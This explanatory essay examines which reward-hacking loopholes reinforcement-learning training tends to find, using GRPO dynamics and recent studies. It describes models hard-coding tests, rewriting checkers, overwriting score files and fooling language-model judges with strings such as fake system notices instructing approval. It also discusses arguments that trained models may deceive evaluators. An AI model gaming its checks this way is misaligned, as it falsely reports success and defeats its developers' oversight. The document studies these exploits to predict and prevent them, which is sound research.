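# Which loopholes training finds: the role of nearby exploits and partial credit

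## Loopholes in a reward and how training searches for them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and training software adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models that write software or solve mathematical problems.

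The reward rarely captures everything the developers want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A loophole is a gap like this one, which lets behaviour the designers did not want score well. Researchers call exploiting loopholes reward hacking or specification gaming.

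Most rewards have many loopholes, and any one training run uses only a few of them. One explanation is that training strengthens things the system already sometimes does, so it finds the loopholes close to existing behaviour.

### A program, ten tests and several ways to cheat

Suppose developers want a language model to write a program that counts the working days between two dates. The model works in a folder that holds a task description, an empty file for the program, and a test script with ten pairs of dates and the right answer for each pair. When the model finishes, the script runs the program on all ten pairs and writes the share of correct answers into a score file. The training software reads the number in that file and uses it as the reward.

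A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model and then scored. The policy is the model, seen as a probability distribution over what it might write or do, so it may well produce two different programs when given the same task twice.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method for language models, samples several rollouts of the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the spread of rewards within the group. If eight programs average 0.5, a program that scored 0.9 has a positive advantage, and the update makes the choices behind it more probable. A program that scored 0.2 has a negative advantage, so its choices become less probable. The calculation uses only the programs' scores, regardless of how they obtained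 them.

This folder has several loopholes. The model can hard-code the tests, which means writing a program that recognises the ten pairs of dates and returns ten stored answers. It can replace the test function with one that always reports success. It can also write its own number into the score file without changing the program or the tests. A milder option is to write a program that ignores public holidays, which passes because none of the ten pairs spans one. Each of these behaviours is an exploit, though people will disagree about whether the last one counts.

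Researchers have built folders very like this one. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a directory where the agent could read, edit and run every file, including the tests. They classify shortcuts like the holiday one separately as "heuristic solutions", which they count as misaligned but not as blatant reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues made a smaller version for studying training itself. Their model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that hits a target, but it can instead change the target or rewrite the check. The score used in training is the proxy reward. A second score, the true reward, records whether the expression solves the original puzzle, and the model never sees it. A rollout counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

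In the working-days example, an honest program, a program with ten stored answers and a replaced test function all receive a reward of 1.0. Editing the score file could give a far higher reward. If the training software uses whatever number is in the file, a model that writes 1,000 there receives a reward of 1,000.

### Two pictures of training

One way to predict which loophole training will find is to treat training as choosing, from all possible policies, the one with the highest average reward. That policy always writes the largest number it can into the score file. You can work this out from the reward without knowing anything about the starting model.

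The other way is to treat training as local search, which improves the current policy through small changes. Training starts from a model that has already been trained on a great deal of ordinary code, and each update uses only the rollouts the model has produced. An update therefore can't reward touching the score file unless some rollout has touched it. The final policy depends on the starting model and on which small changes increased the reward along the way.

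The standard formal definition of reward hacking fits both pictures. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take two reward functions and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

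So some change of policy within the set improves one score and worsens the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives one point for a clean attic and none for a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, because no choice of rooms raises the proxy score while lowering the number of clean rooms. In the working-days example, π might be an honest program that gets nine pairs right and π′ a program with ten stored answers.

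Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set contains every policy, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this makes "unhackable" far too restrictive a standard for a proxy. The theorem also implies that nearly every reward is hackable, so the existence of a loophole is poor evidence that a training run will use it. Skalse and colleagues chose to make "no assumptions about the path through policy space", arguing that researchers understand deep reinforcement learning poorly and that its results are often erratic and suboptimal. The local-search account makes assumptions about that path to explain which loopholes training finds.

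### Who disputes the first picture, and who defends it

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against reasoning about trained systems as if training had reached the optimum. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms, such as value iteration, find an optimal policy. Value iteration estimates the value of every situation and passes large rewards backwards from neighbour to neighbour until even distant situations reflect them. Turner objects that the conditions of such theorems fail in practice, because no real agent tries every action. In Turner's description, reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

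Turner's main thesis is that systems trained this way will not come to value reward for its own sake. Turner restricts it to methods that adjust a policy directly from sampled behaviour, without a model of the environment. The local-search account relies only on the point about exploration. It could be true even if the thesis about motives is false, because hard-coding a test requires no desire for reward.

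Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, argued the opposite about very capable systems. Cotra imagined a model that plans creatively and understands how its developers train it. Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward. Cotra argued that training pushes the model to maximise its expected reward, so the model will learn to deceive. In the appendices, Cotra put the burden of proof on anyone who expects otherwise, because they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent, the procedure behind each small update, consistently falls short of the best result. Cotra would want to see researchers correctly predict how it falls short many times.

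That demand is fair. Local search is one candidate explanation for the shortfall, and researchers can test it by naming the loophole before a run begins. Turner and Cotra also disagree less than they seem to. In the appendices, Cotra discusses tampering with recorded scores, much like the score file above, and remarks that even an exploratory attempt would reinforce itself. Both writers therefore need a first attempt to occur. Turner thinks it has to come from what the system already tends to do, whereas in Cotra's account the model can arrive at it by planning.

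More recent work from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, allows for both possibilities. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A policy with that goal might look for loopholes where it had never been rewarded. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) agree that training favours whatever produces high-scoring behaviour, but add that many current models probably finish training without learning some profitable hacks because the models never explored them.

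### The account in four claims

1. Training reinforces only behaviour that the policy samples, or behaviour that resembles it.
2. An exploit that takes many steps needs some reward along the way.
3. Incomplete checks supply that reward.
4. Training therefore finds loopholes near current behaviour and leaves remote ones alone.

Claim 1 includes the phrase about resemblance because one network produces all of the model's behaviour, so an update that strengthens one habit can also strengthen similar ones. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat at their arithmetic puzzle also cheated on ordinary coding problems outside the training set.

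Some arithmetic shows why claim 2 matters. Suppose tampering with the score file takes three unusual actions in a row: finding the file, working out its format, and overwriting it after the script has finished. If the policy takes each action once in a hundred opportunities, the whole sequence occurs in one rollout in a million. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model for 300 steps of 256 rollouts, 76,800 in all. At that scale the complete exploit would appear about once in thirteen runs, and a single appearance might not be enough for the policy to learn it. Rewarding each step separately would make the complete exploit much more likely.

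Hard-coding earns such reward in the working-days example. A program that computes the answers for most dates but stores the answer for one awkward pair scores 0.7 instead of 0.6. Storing a second answer raises the score to 0.8. The ten tests are an incomplete check, meaning that they run automatically and usually tell good programs from bad but do not cover everything the developers want. They also give partial credit, which is reward for an incomplete result. Together, these two features reward each step towards a program that consists only of stored answers. The score file offers no reward for intermediate steps, so a model that finds the file and goes no further gains nothing.

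For claim 4 to be informative, researchers must be able to measure adjacency, the closeness of an exploit to current behaviour, in advance. If "near" simply meant "found in the end", the claim would be true by definition. The most direct measure is how likely the current policy is to produce the exploit. Adjacency also changes during training. Once a policy routinely stores answers, it may become fairly likely to read them directly from the test file, although the original model would hardly ever have done so.

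### Three rival predictors

Simpler quantities, most obviously the exploit's payoff, might predict just as well which exploit training finds. If payoff determines the outcome, training finds the score-file exploit in the working-days example, and two exploits with equal payoffs should be equally common.

In *Countdown-Code*, shifting the target and rewriting the check both earn a proxy reward of 1. Khalifa and colleagues examined two models that had learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, shifted the target in every hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test file in nearly all of its hacks. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on examples from a stronger model. About 1.2% of these were hacks, and the stronger model's methods included tampering with the verification code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a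 specific exploit as well as a general readiness to cheat. The reward can't explain why the two models used different hacks, but their difference in size might, as well as their difference in training.

Another possible explanation is how often the checker errs. Developers can measure this without training, by feeding the checker wrong or empty answers and counting how many it accepts. The error rate matters most where a language model does the grading, since some of these judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct solution to a math problem. It can't predict which loophole training will find in the working-days folder, because the script always accepts both stored answers and a replaced test function. Lyu and colleagues also point to an earlier result that doesn't fit this explanation. One judge accepted bad answers at high rates without any model exploiting it in training, while a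 more accurate judge built from it was exploited.

The last rival explanation is the model's capability. Krakovna and colleagues expected better learning algorithms to find intricate solutions that worse ones would miss, which would make careful specification more important as algorithms improve. Evidence from coding agents is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, and compared their results on visible tests with their results on hidden tests that combine the same features. Every frontier agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden results. Some of that gap may not come from hacking, since a weak model can get each feature right but fail to make them work together. Gabor and colleagues found that the more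 capable of Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less, but they could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder problems.

Both benchmarks test agents after training. In the training runs of Khalifa and colleagues, which all began with the same slightly contaminated examples, two Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters came to cheat on most puzzles, while smaller models cheated much less. Llama3.1-8B, which is of similar size to the two Qwen models, hardly cheated at all. Capability is a property of the model, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between the score file and the stored answers. It could still matter indirectly if a stronger model sometimes tries, unprompted, a sequence of actions that a weaker one never would.

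## Why training can only strengthen what the model already produces

Training reinforces only behaviour that the policy samples, or behaviour that resembles it. This follows from the arithmetic of a single update. Suppose a model has only a few possible outputs for one prompt, each a complete response such as a whole program. The model computes a number called a logit for each output. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to an output's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

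### One update, step by step

The policy samples an output, the scoring procedure gives it a reward, and the training software subtracts the average reward to get the advantage, A. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) sets out what happens next. If the sampled output had probability P, its logit changes by

η(1 − P)A

and the logit of any other output, with probability Q, changes by

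−ηQA

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. These changes add up to zero, so an update raises some outputs at the expense of others.

Suppose that in the working-days folder the model writes an honest program 99% of the time and a program with ten stored answers 1% of the time. One rollout stores the answers and earns an advantage of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the logit of the stored-answer program rises by 0.0495 and the logit of the honest program falls by the same amount. The probability of storing answers rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

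If the rollout had instead been an honest program with an advantage of the same size, the logit of the stored answers would have moved by only 0.0005, in a direction that depended only on how the honest program scored. The reward for storing answers would have had no effect, because no rollout had earned it.

The policy stores answers in only one rollout in a hundred, so the larger change is rare. Averaged over many rollouts, an output's logit changes by the product of the learning rate, the output's probability and its advantage.

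### Two ways for an exploit to gain

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive the average change for a policy whose outputs can resemble one another. They describe each output y by a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector φ(y). The logit is the inner product of that vector with the trainable parameters, meaning that the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Their Proposition 1 is:

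rate of change of y's logit = π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here π(y) is the probability of output y, A(y) is its advantage, and ‖φ(y)‖² is the squared length of its feature vector. The sum runs over every other output z. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive if the two vectors point in similar directions, zero if they are perpendicular, and negative if they point in opposing directions.

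Everything before the plus sign is the exploit's own contribution. It is proportional to the exploit's probability, so an exploit that the policy never produces contributes nothing, however high its reward would be. An exploit with probability 0.0001 and an advantage of 1 raises its logit half as fast as one with probability 0.01 and an advantage of 0.02.

Everything after the plus sign is carry-over from other outputs and does not include the exploit's own probability. Suppose many rollouts produce programs that compute most of the dates but store the answer for one awkward pair, and these programs score above average. Each update that strengthens them also strengthens a program that stores ten answers, as long as the two have similar features, even if no rollout has ever stored all ten. This gives a second, exact definition of adjacency, in which an exploit is close to current behaviour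 if its features have large inner products with those of outputs that training already rewards.

Carry-over can also suppress an exploit. If clumsy edits to the test script crash it and score zero, training makes those edits and similar ones less likely, which may include the competent edit that would have scored 1.0.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly learning from some obstacles can carry over to others. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a locked chest, usually removes an obstacle. After the familiar tool has failed several times, the other available tool is more likely to work. The researchers made timely switching rare in the training games, then applied reinforcement learning to nine obstacles. In one run, the model never tried switching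 tools at one of the obstacles, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because switching had succeeded at the others. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch at none of the nine obstacles, 53 learned to switch at all nine, and 19 fell in between. The models seem to have learned one general skill, although the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings to confirm this.

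Real networks have no fixed feature vectors. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, replaces them with the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small update on one sample changes the model's predictions on another. One part of this kernel compares the network's internal features, but it distinguishes poorly between samples. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means the same direction. Finer distinctions depend on a second part, computed from gradients, which changes during training. Researchers using this sense of adjacency on a large model would therefore have to keep measuring it throughout the run.

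### How long an exploit takes to take off

Proposition 1 gives a formula for how fast an exploit spreads when there are only two outputs and no carry-over between them. The exploit has reward 1 and probability p, and the alternative has reward v < 1. Both feature vectors have length 1, and their inner product is zero.

1. The average reward is p + (1 − p)v.
2. The exploit's advantage is (1 − v)(1 − p), and the alternative's is −(1 − v)p.
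3. Multiplying each advantage by its output's probability gives the two rates of change. The exploit's logit rises at (1 − v)p(1 − p), and the alternative's falls at the same rate.
4. The gap between the logits therefore widens at 2(1 − v)p(1 − p).
5. Under the softmax, p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate at which the gap widens.

Writing p′ for the rate of change of p, the result is

p′ = 2(1 − v)p²(1 − p)²

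The square on p matters most. An exploit that is ten times rarer grows a hundred times more slowly in absolute terms, because the policy samples it less often and each logit change also moves a small probability less. While p is small, the formula is close to p′ = 2(1 − v)p². Its solution stays almost flat for a long time and then shoots up at about

t = 1 / (2(1 − v)p₀)

where p₀ is the starting probability. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η updates, so at a learning rate of 0.1 it is ten updates.

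If the alternative earns a reward of 0.2, an exploit that starts at a frequency of 0.01 starts to rise quickly after about 62 units of time. One that starts at 0.0001 takes about 6,250. Half of that time passes before its frequency reaches 0.0002, so a developer who watched only the frequency would see little change until late in the run.

The payoff also affects the time to take-off. Raising v from 0.2 to 0.9 makes the exploit's advantage much smaller, so take-off takes eight times as long. But starting probabilities can differ by factors of thousands or millions, and the payoff gap usually varies far less than that when all scores lie between 0 and 1.

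### The sampling limit

The calculation so far uses exact averages, so even an output with a probability of one in a billion contributes slightly to every update. In real training, only sampled outputs contribute. The table compares the formula with the number of times an exploit would appear in the 76,800 rollouts of a run by Lyu and colleagues if its probability stayed at its starting value.

| Starting probability | Estimated take-off time (v = 0.2) | Exact time until the exploit reaches 50% | Expected appearances in 76,800 rollouts |
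| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 62 | 68 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 625 | 633 | 77 |
| 0.0001 | 6,250 | 6,261 | 7.7 |
| 0.00001 | 62,500 | 62,514 | 0.77 |

In the last row, the exploit has a 46% chance of never appearing. Even if it appears a few times, training may not strengthen it. When Lyu and colleagues trained a policy that they had not primed with exploits, against a judge known to be vulnerable, only 5 of its 76,800 responses used any of the 14 exploit types they tracked, and none of the exploits became common.

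Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, make the same distinction for correct solutions. A softmax gives every possible text some positive probability, so a model could in principle produce any of them. But it will rarely produce a given text in n samples if that text's probability is far below 1/n.

GRPO adds another condition because it compares rollouts within a group. It reinforces an exploit only if some other rollout in the group scores lower. If every rollout scores the same, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. *ExTra* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration, gives a short proof of this and notes that if developers also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, that penalty still acts. In the working-days folder, if seven honest programs and one program with stored answers all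 score 1.0, the model learns nothing from that group.

Many groups do produce an update but contain no example of the exploit. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens to a rare correct solution, and the same calculation applies to a rare exploit that earns full reward. Let μ be the probability that a rollout earns the reward by any method, τ the probability that it does so by the rare one, and N the group size. The chance that a group produces an update without including the rare method is

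(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

Suppose a model's outputs earn the reward half the time (μ = 0.5), and one particular rewarded output has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample (τ = 0.01). The chance that a group has both rewarded and unrewarded outputs, and so produces an update, but doesn't include that particular output is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 8% for groups of 256. Such updates strengthen the rewarded outputs that did appear. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the missing output can become less likely even though it would have scored just as well.

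Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed this loss. When timely switching made up at most one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning also reduced the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half.

They then found that the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, calculated from the model before reinforcement learning, predicts which runs succeed. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning, 35 gave 50%, and 80 gave 90%. These thresholds are specific to these puzzles and this training recipe, but they show that a single lucky success usually isn't enough. Whether a switch is too rare to learn also depends on the amount of training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

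### When errors on improbable outputs are harmless

If an exploit's own contribution is proportional to its probability, a mistake in the reward for a very improbable output should hardly matter. Proposition 2 of Shang and colleagues turns this idea into a guarantee. Imagine two training runs that start from the same model. One uses the faulty reward, and the other uses a corrected reward that differs only on a set Z of outputs. If the starting probability of Z satisfies

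π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

then up to time T, the two policies never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Δ is the largest reward error on Z, and B is the length of the longest feature vector.

The proposition's weakness is that the limit on Z's starting value shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. With an error of 1, feature vectors of length 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, Z must start below about one in a million for a run of one unit of time, and below one in 24 billion for two. Each further unit divides the limit by about 22,000. For a run of 62 units, the limit is below 10⁻²⁷⁰, so the proposition guarantees nothing about any exploit that a developer would worry about.

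In the two-output case, by contrast, an exploit that starts at a probability of 0.0001 reaches only 0.000101 after 62 units of time. The guarantee is much stricter because it has to hold for every arrangement of features, including those with strong carry-over. Suppose similar outputs raise the exploit's logit 0.1 per unit of time faster than the average logit rises. The exploit's probability then climbs from 0.0001 to 0.01 in about 46 units, whereas it would take nearly 6,200 units on its own. The lift ends when the similar outputs no longer beat the average, but by then the exploit may be common enough to grow through its own samples.

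Shang and colleagues list three simplifications behind both propositions: a single prompt, exact gradients, and a linear softmax policy with fixed features. Exact gradients make improbable exploits look more reachable than they are, because a finite run can't sample every output. The other two simplifications leave out ways for an exploit to spread. Real training mixes thousands of prompts, so a behavior learned on one can carry over to another, as switching did in the puzzle models. A network's features also change during training, so outputs that were unrelated at the start can come to resemble each other.

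### Telling adjacency apart from payoff, simplicity and length

The most direct way to measure an exploit's adjacency is to sample the policy and count how often the exploit appears. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting model. If an exploit appears in none of a model's 4,000 responses, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below 0.00075. For rarer behavior, researchers can compute the probability instead of counting samples. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, whose models sometimes chose the right tool only once in 100,000 decisions, read the probability of that choice directly from the model.

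A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For longer texts, it matters a great deal whether likelihood is measured as this total or as an average per token. Lyu and colleagues combined the total likelihood with the judge's error rate, and the resulting score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.6% of the time. When they used the per-token average instead, the figure fell to 54.3%, barely better than guessing. The judge's error rate alone achieved 93.7%, so adding the per-token average made the prediction worse.

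The per-token average favours short, repetitive strings. One exploit was the same three-word verdict written five times in a row. Once a model has written the verdict twice, the next repetition is easy to predict, so the average is high even if the model would almost never begin such a response. A model may also rarely produce a string that is simple. A lone opening brace is about as simple as an output can be, yet only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 exploit types, which include the lone brace.

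Shang and colleagues tried to predict which of 13 reward models would train a language model best, giving less weight to scoring errors on outputs that the language model was unlikely to produce. The weighting did not consistently help, and they concluded that errors on unlikely outputs were probably not the main reason why standard accuracy predicts so poorly. But their weights used a length-adjusted probability, which is closely related to the per-token average that failed for Lyu and colleagues. This may help explain the result, and it means the experiment is only weak evidence about total likelihood.

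The number of actions in an exploit is also a poor guide to how often the policy produces it, because length matters only through the product of the actions' probabilities. An exploit with ten steps, each of which the policy takes 90% of the time once it has taken the one before, occurs in about 35% of rollouts. An exploit that needs only a single unusual command is far less likely if that command has probability 0.0001.

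The size of the reward is harder to separate from adjacency, because both appear in the take-off formula. If an exploit could earn 1,000 instead of 1, as in the score file, it would take off in about 500 units even from a starting probability of one in a million. Standard GRPO largely removes this effect by dividing by the spread of rewards in the group. According to Lyu and colleagues, a rewarded rollout in a group of eight has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that earns the reward. For a lone success, that is about 2.5. If seven rollouts tie and the eighth writes 1,000 into the score file, its advantage is still about 2.5. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, and in those versions the size of the reward would count in full.

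Training can even miss a larger reward permanently. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a model that has to choose the right kind of step several times in a row. Always choosing correctly can earn full reward every time, while always choosing the opposite earns a reward half the time. If the starting model makes the correct choice too rarely, training provably settles on the worse option. A correct choice surrounded by wrong ones brings no clear gain, so training does little to strengthen it. Shang and colleagues similarly prove that a likely output with a middling reward can delay a better one for an arbitrarily long time.

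### New behaviour from familiar steps

"What the model already produces" has to mean what the current policy produces, because training can build behaviour that the starting model never showed. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model to shorten strings of symbols one rule at a time, then gave it problems that were too long to solve that way within its length limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

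Because the researchers knew every rule, they could trace how this happened. Training first strengthened single-rule steps, which were enough to solve the easiest problems, and these problems made up 60% of the training mix. After about 5,000 iterations, the model increasingly merged several rules into one valid step, and by about 12,500 iterations, merged steps outnumbered single-rule ones. The model still had to sample each merged step before training could reward it, but earlier rewards had already changed the policy it sampled from.

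Studies disagree on how often this happens in large models. Wu and colleagues compared six reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with their starting models, allowing thousands of attempts at each mathematics question. Questions that only the trained model could solve made up at most 2% of its successes. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed to solve 175 that its starting model had. But *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents kept outperforming their starting models as the number of attempts grew, under three training algorithms.

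The difference may come from the tasks, because an agent makes many decisions in a row and improvements in each one multiply. If a task takes 20 correct decisions and the starting model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each decision to 90% brings the success rate to 12%, although each correct decision was already common. An exploit made of 20 familiar actions could emerge in the same way, as long as something in training rewards those actions before the model has put them together.

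## Predicting before training which loophole will be found

The local-search account is circular if researchers call an exploit nearby only because training found it, since the account would then fit any outcome. If the robot arm had learned to knock the block off the table instead of flipping it, they could have called that exploit nearby too.

To avoid this, researchers have to specify the distance to each exploit before training and then check whether the model finds the nearer ones first. They can do so by building the distance into the task. In an appendix to *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models trained on prompts containing a hint that led to the rewarded answer either directly or through one, two or three further hops. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps, and each added hop delayed exploitation.

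Researchers can also measure how close a policy is to loopholes that nobody designed. Training can reinforce an exploit only when the policy produces it and the checker accepts it. An exploit's propensity is the share of rollouts that show it, and its false-positive rate is the share of those rollouts that the checker wrongly accepts. Its exposure is the product of the two. For example, if an exploit appears in 2.13% of rollouts and the checker accepts it 61% of the time, its exposure is about 1.3%, and a training step of 256 rollouts should contain about 3.3 rewarded copies. In the working-days folder, the script always accepts stored answers and replaced tests, so the exposure of each equals its propensity.

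### Fourteen exploits and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy will learn first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. A separate rule-based checker, not used in training, recorded which answers were correct.

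The exploits were 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. They include a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" alone, an unsupported claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice with instructions to approve the answer. The researchers submitted a standard version of each to seven judges on 471 problems. One judge's false-positive rate was at most 0.4% for every exploit, while another judge accepted an unsupported claim of correctness on 90% of the problems.

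The original model almost never produced any of these strings, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with exploits. Each exploit made up 0.3% of the examples for one starting model, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for a third. Training therefore began from three different propensities for each exploit, with the same judge, which helps separate the effect of propensity from anything peculiar to the string.

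They then ran GRPO 36 times. Every ten steps they tested the policy and counted wrong answers that the judge accepted. An exploit's onset was the first test at which its share of answers was at least five percentage points above its starting level, if the next test confirmed the rise.

In all 12 runs where exploitation took hold, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which the researchers had calculated before training. That exploit had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it had neither.

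Propensity alone was the worst predictor here, but this is weak evidence against an account based on closeness to current behaviour, because the experiment varied propensity relatively little. The largest seeding dose was only 13 times the smallest, while false-positive rates ranged from zero to 90%. Unseeded exploits can differ in propensity by factors of thousands.

The experiment also explains why the more accurate judge described earlier was easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against that judge and against the original judge it was built from. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, policies learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a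 poor predictor of whether it will accept the odd strings a policy might try.

### Setting propensity against the false-positive rate

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two exploits and chose pairs for which the predictors disagreed. In four runs, the exploit that came first had between 3.6 and 5.6 times the propensity of the other, although the judge accepted it less often. In the other two runs, the exploit that came first was slightly rarer than the other, but the judge accepted it three times as often. Before training, the researchers had recorded which exploit they expected to come first and a time window for its onset, and all six onsets fell inside their windows.

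They also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one exploit, as a developer might patch a known loophole. In two of these runs, they blocked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate, and this did not change which exploit came first. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had originally come first, and training moved on to a different one with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

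The table shows how often each predictor correctly named the first exploit.

| Predictor | 12 main runs with exploitation | 6 runs with two seeded exploits | 4 runs with one exploit blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

These runs are not all independent, because the 12 main runs began from three starting models. Each two-exploit run had its own, for a total of nine starting models. Exposure correctly predicted which loophole would be found in every run from all nine models. Propensity alone did so for four of the models, and the false-positive rate alone for two.

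### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard and an easy set of problems. The original model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs had the same judge and starting model and differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. One exploit spread on hard problems starting from an expected 1.92 rewards per step, while some failed to spread on easy problems even though the policy should have earned about nine rewards per step from them at the start.

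GRPO's advantage formula explains much of the difference, because each reward counts for less when rewards are common. In a group of eight, a rewarded response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of responses that earn the reward. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, for an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, and 61% to 67% of responses to easy problems, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. Each accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

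Rejected exploits matter too, because training pushes the policy away from them. An accepted response scores 1 − q above the group's average, and a rejected one scores q below it. If the judge accepts an exploit with probability f, its average reward relative to the group is therefore

f(1 − q) − (1 − f)q = f − q

An exploit therefore gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. The judge accepts the lone brace 63% of the time, so the brace gains on hard problems, where q is about 20%, but not on easy ones, where q is about 64%.

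This also explains the one wrong prediction in the blocking runs. Exposure predicted that the fake system notice would spread, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the notice brought little benefit and never spread. In the 24 runs with their four main judges, Lyu and colleagues' score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time when it included the comparison with q, and 97.4% of the time when it used exposure alone.

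As the first exploit spreads during a run, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's own acceptance rate, and only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can still spread. In three of the four two-exploit runs in which the more common exploit had the lower false-positive rate, the second exploit had its onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. In the fourth run, the second exploit had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the first one stayed. Exposure at the start thus predicts which exploit comes first, but developers have to measure again during training to predict the next one.

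The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of two collections, so they may differ in ways other than difficulty, which weakens the comparison.

### How long the first exploit takes, and the problem of seeding

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Writing x for the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start and t for the onset step, Lyu and colleagues fitted the line

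log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

to the 12 first onsets. A slope of −1.03 means that halving the exposure roughly doubles the time to onset. This agrees with the take-off formula for two outputs, in which time is proportional to one over the starting probability. It would also follow if an exploit needed a roughly fixed number of rewards to take off. In practice, the exploits had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. The forecasts were loose, however. For one run, the researchers predicted onset at step 82 with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and it came at step 60. All six two-exploit runs reached onset earlier than the middle of their windows.

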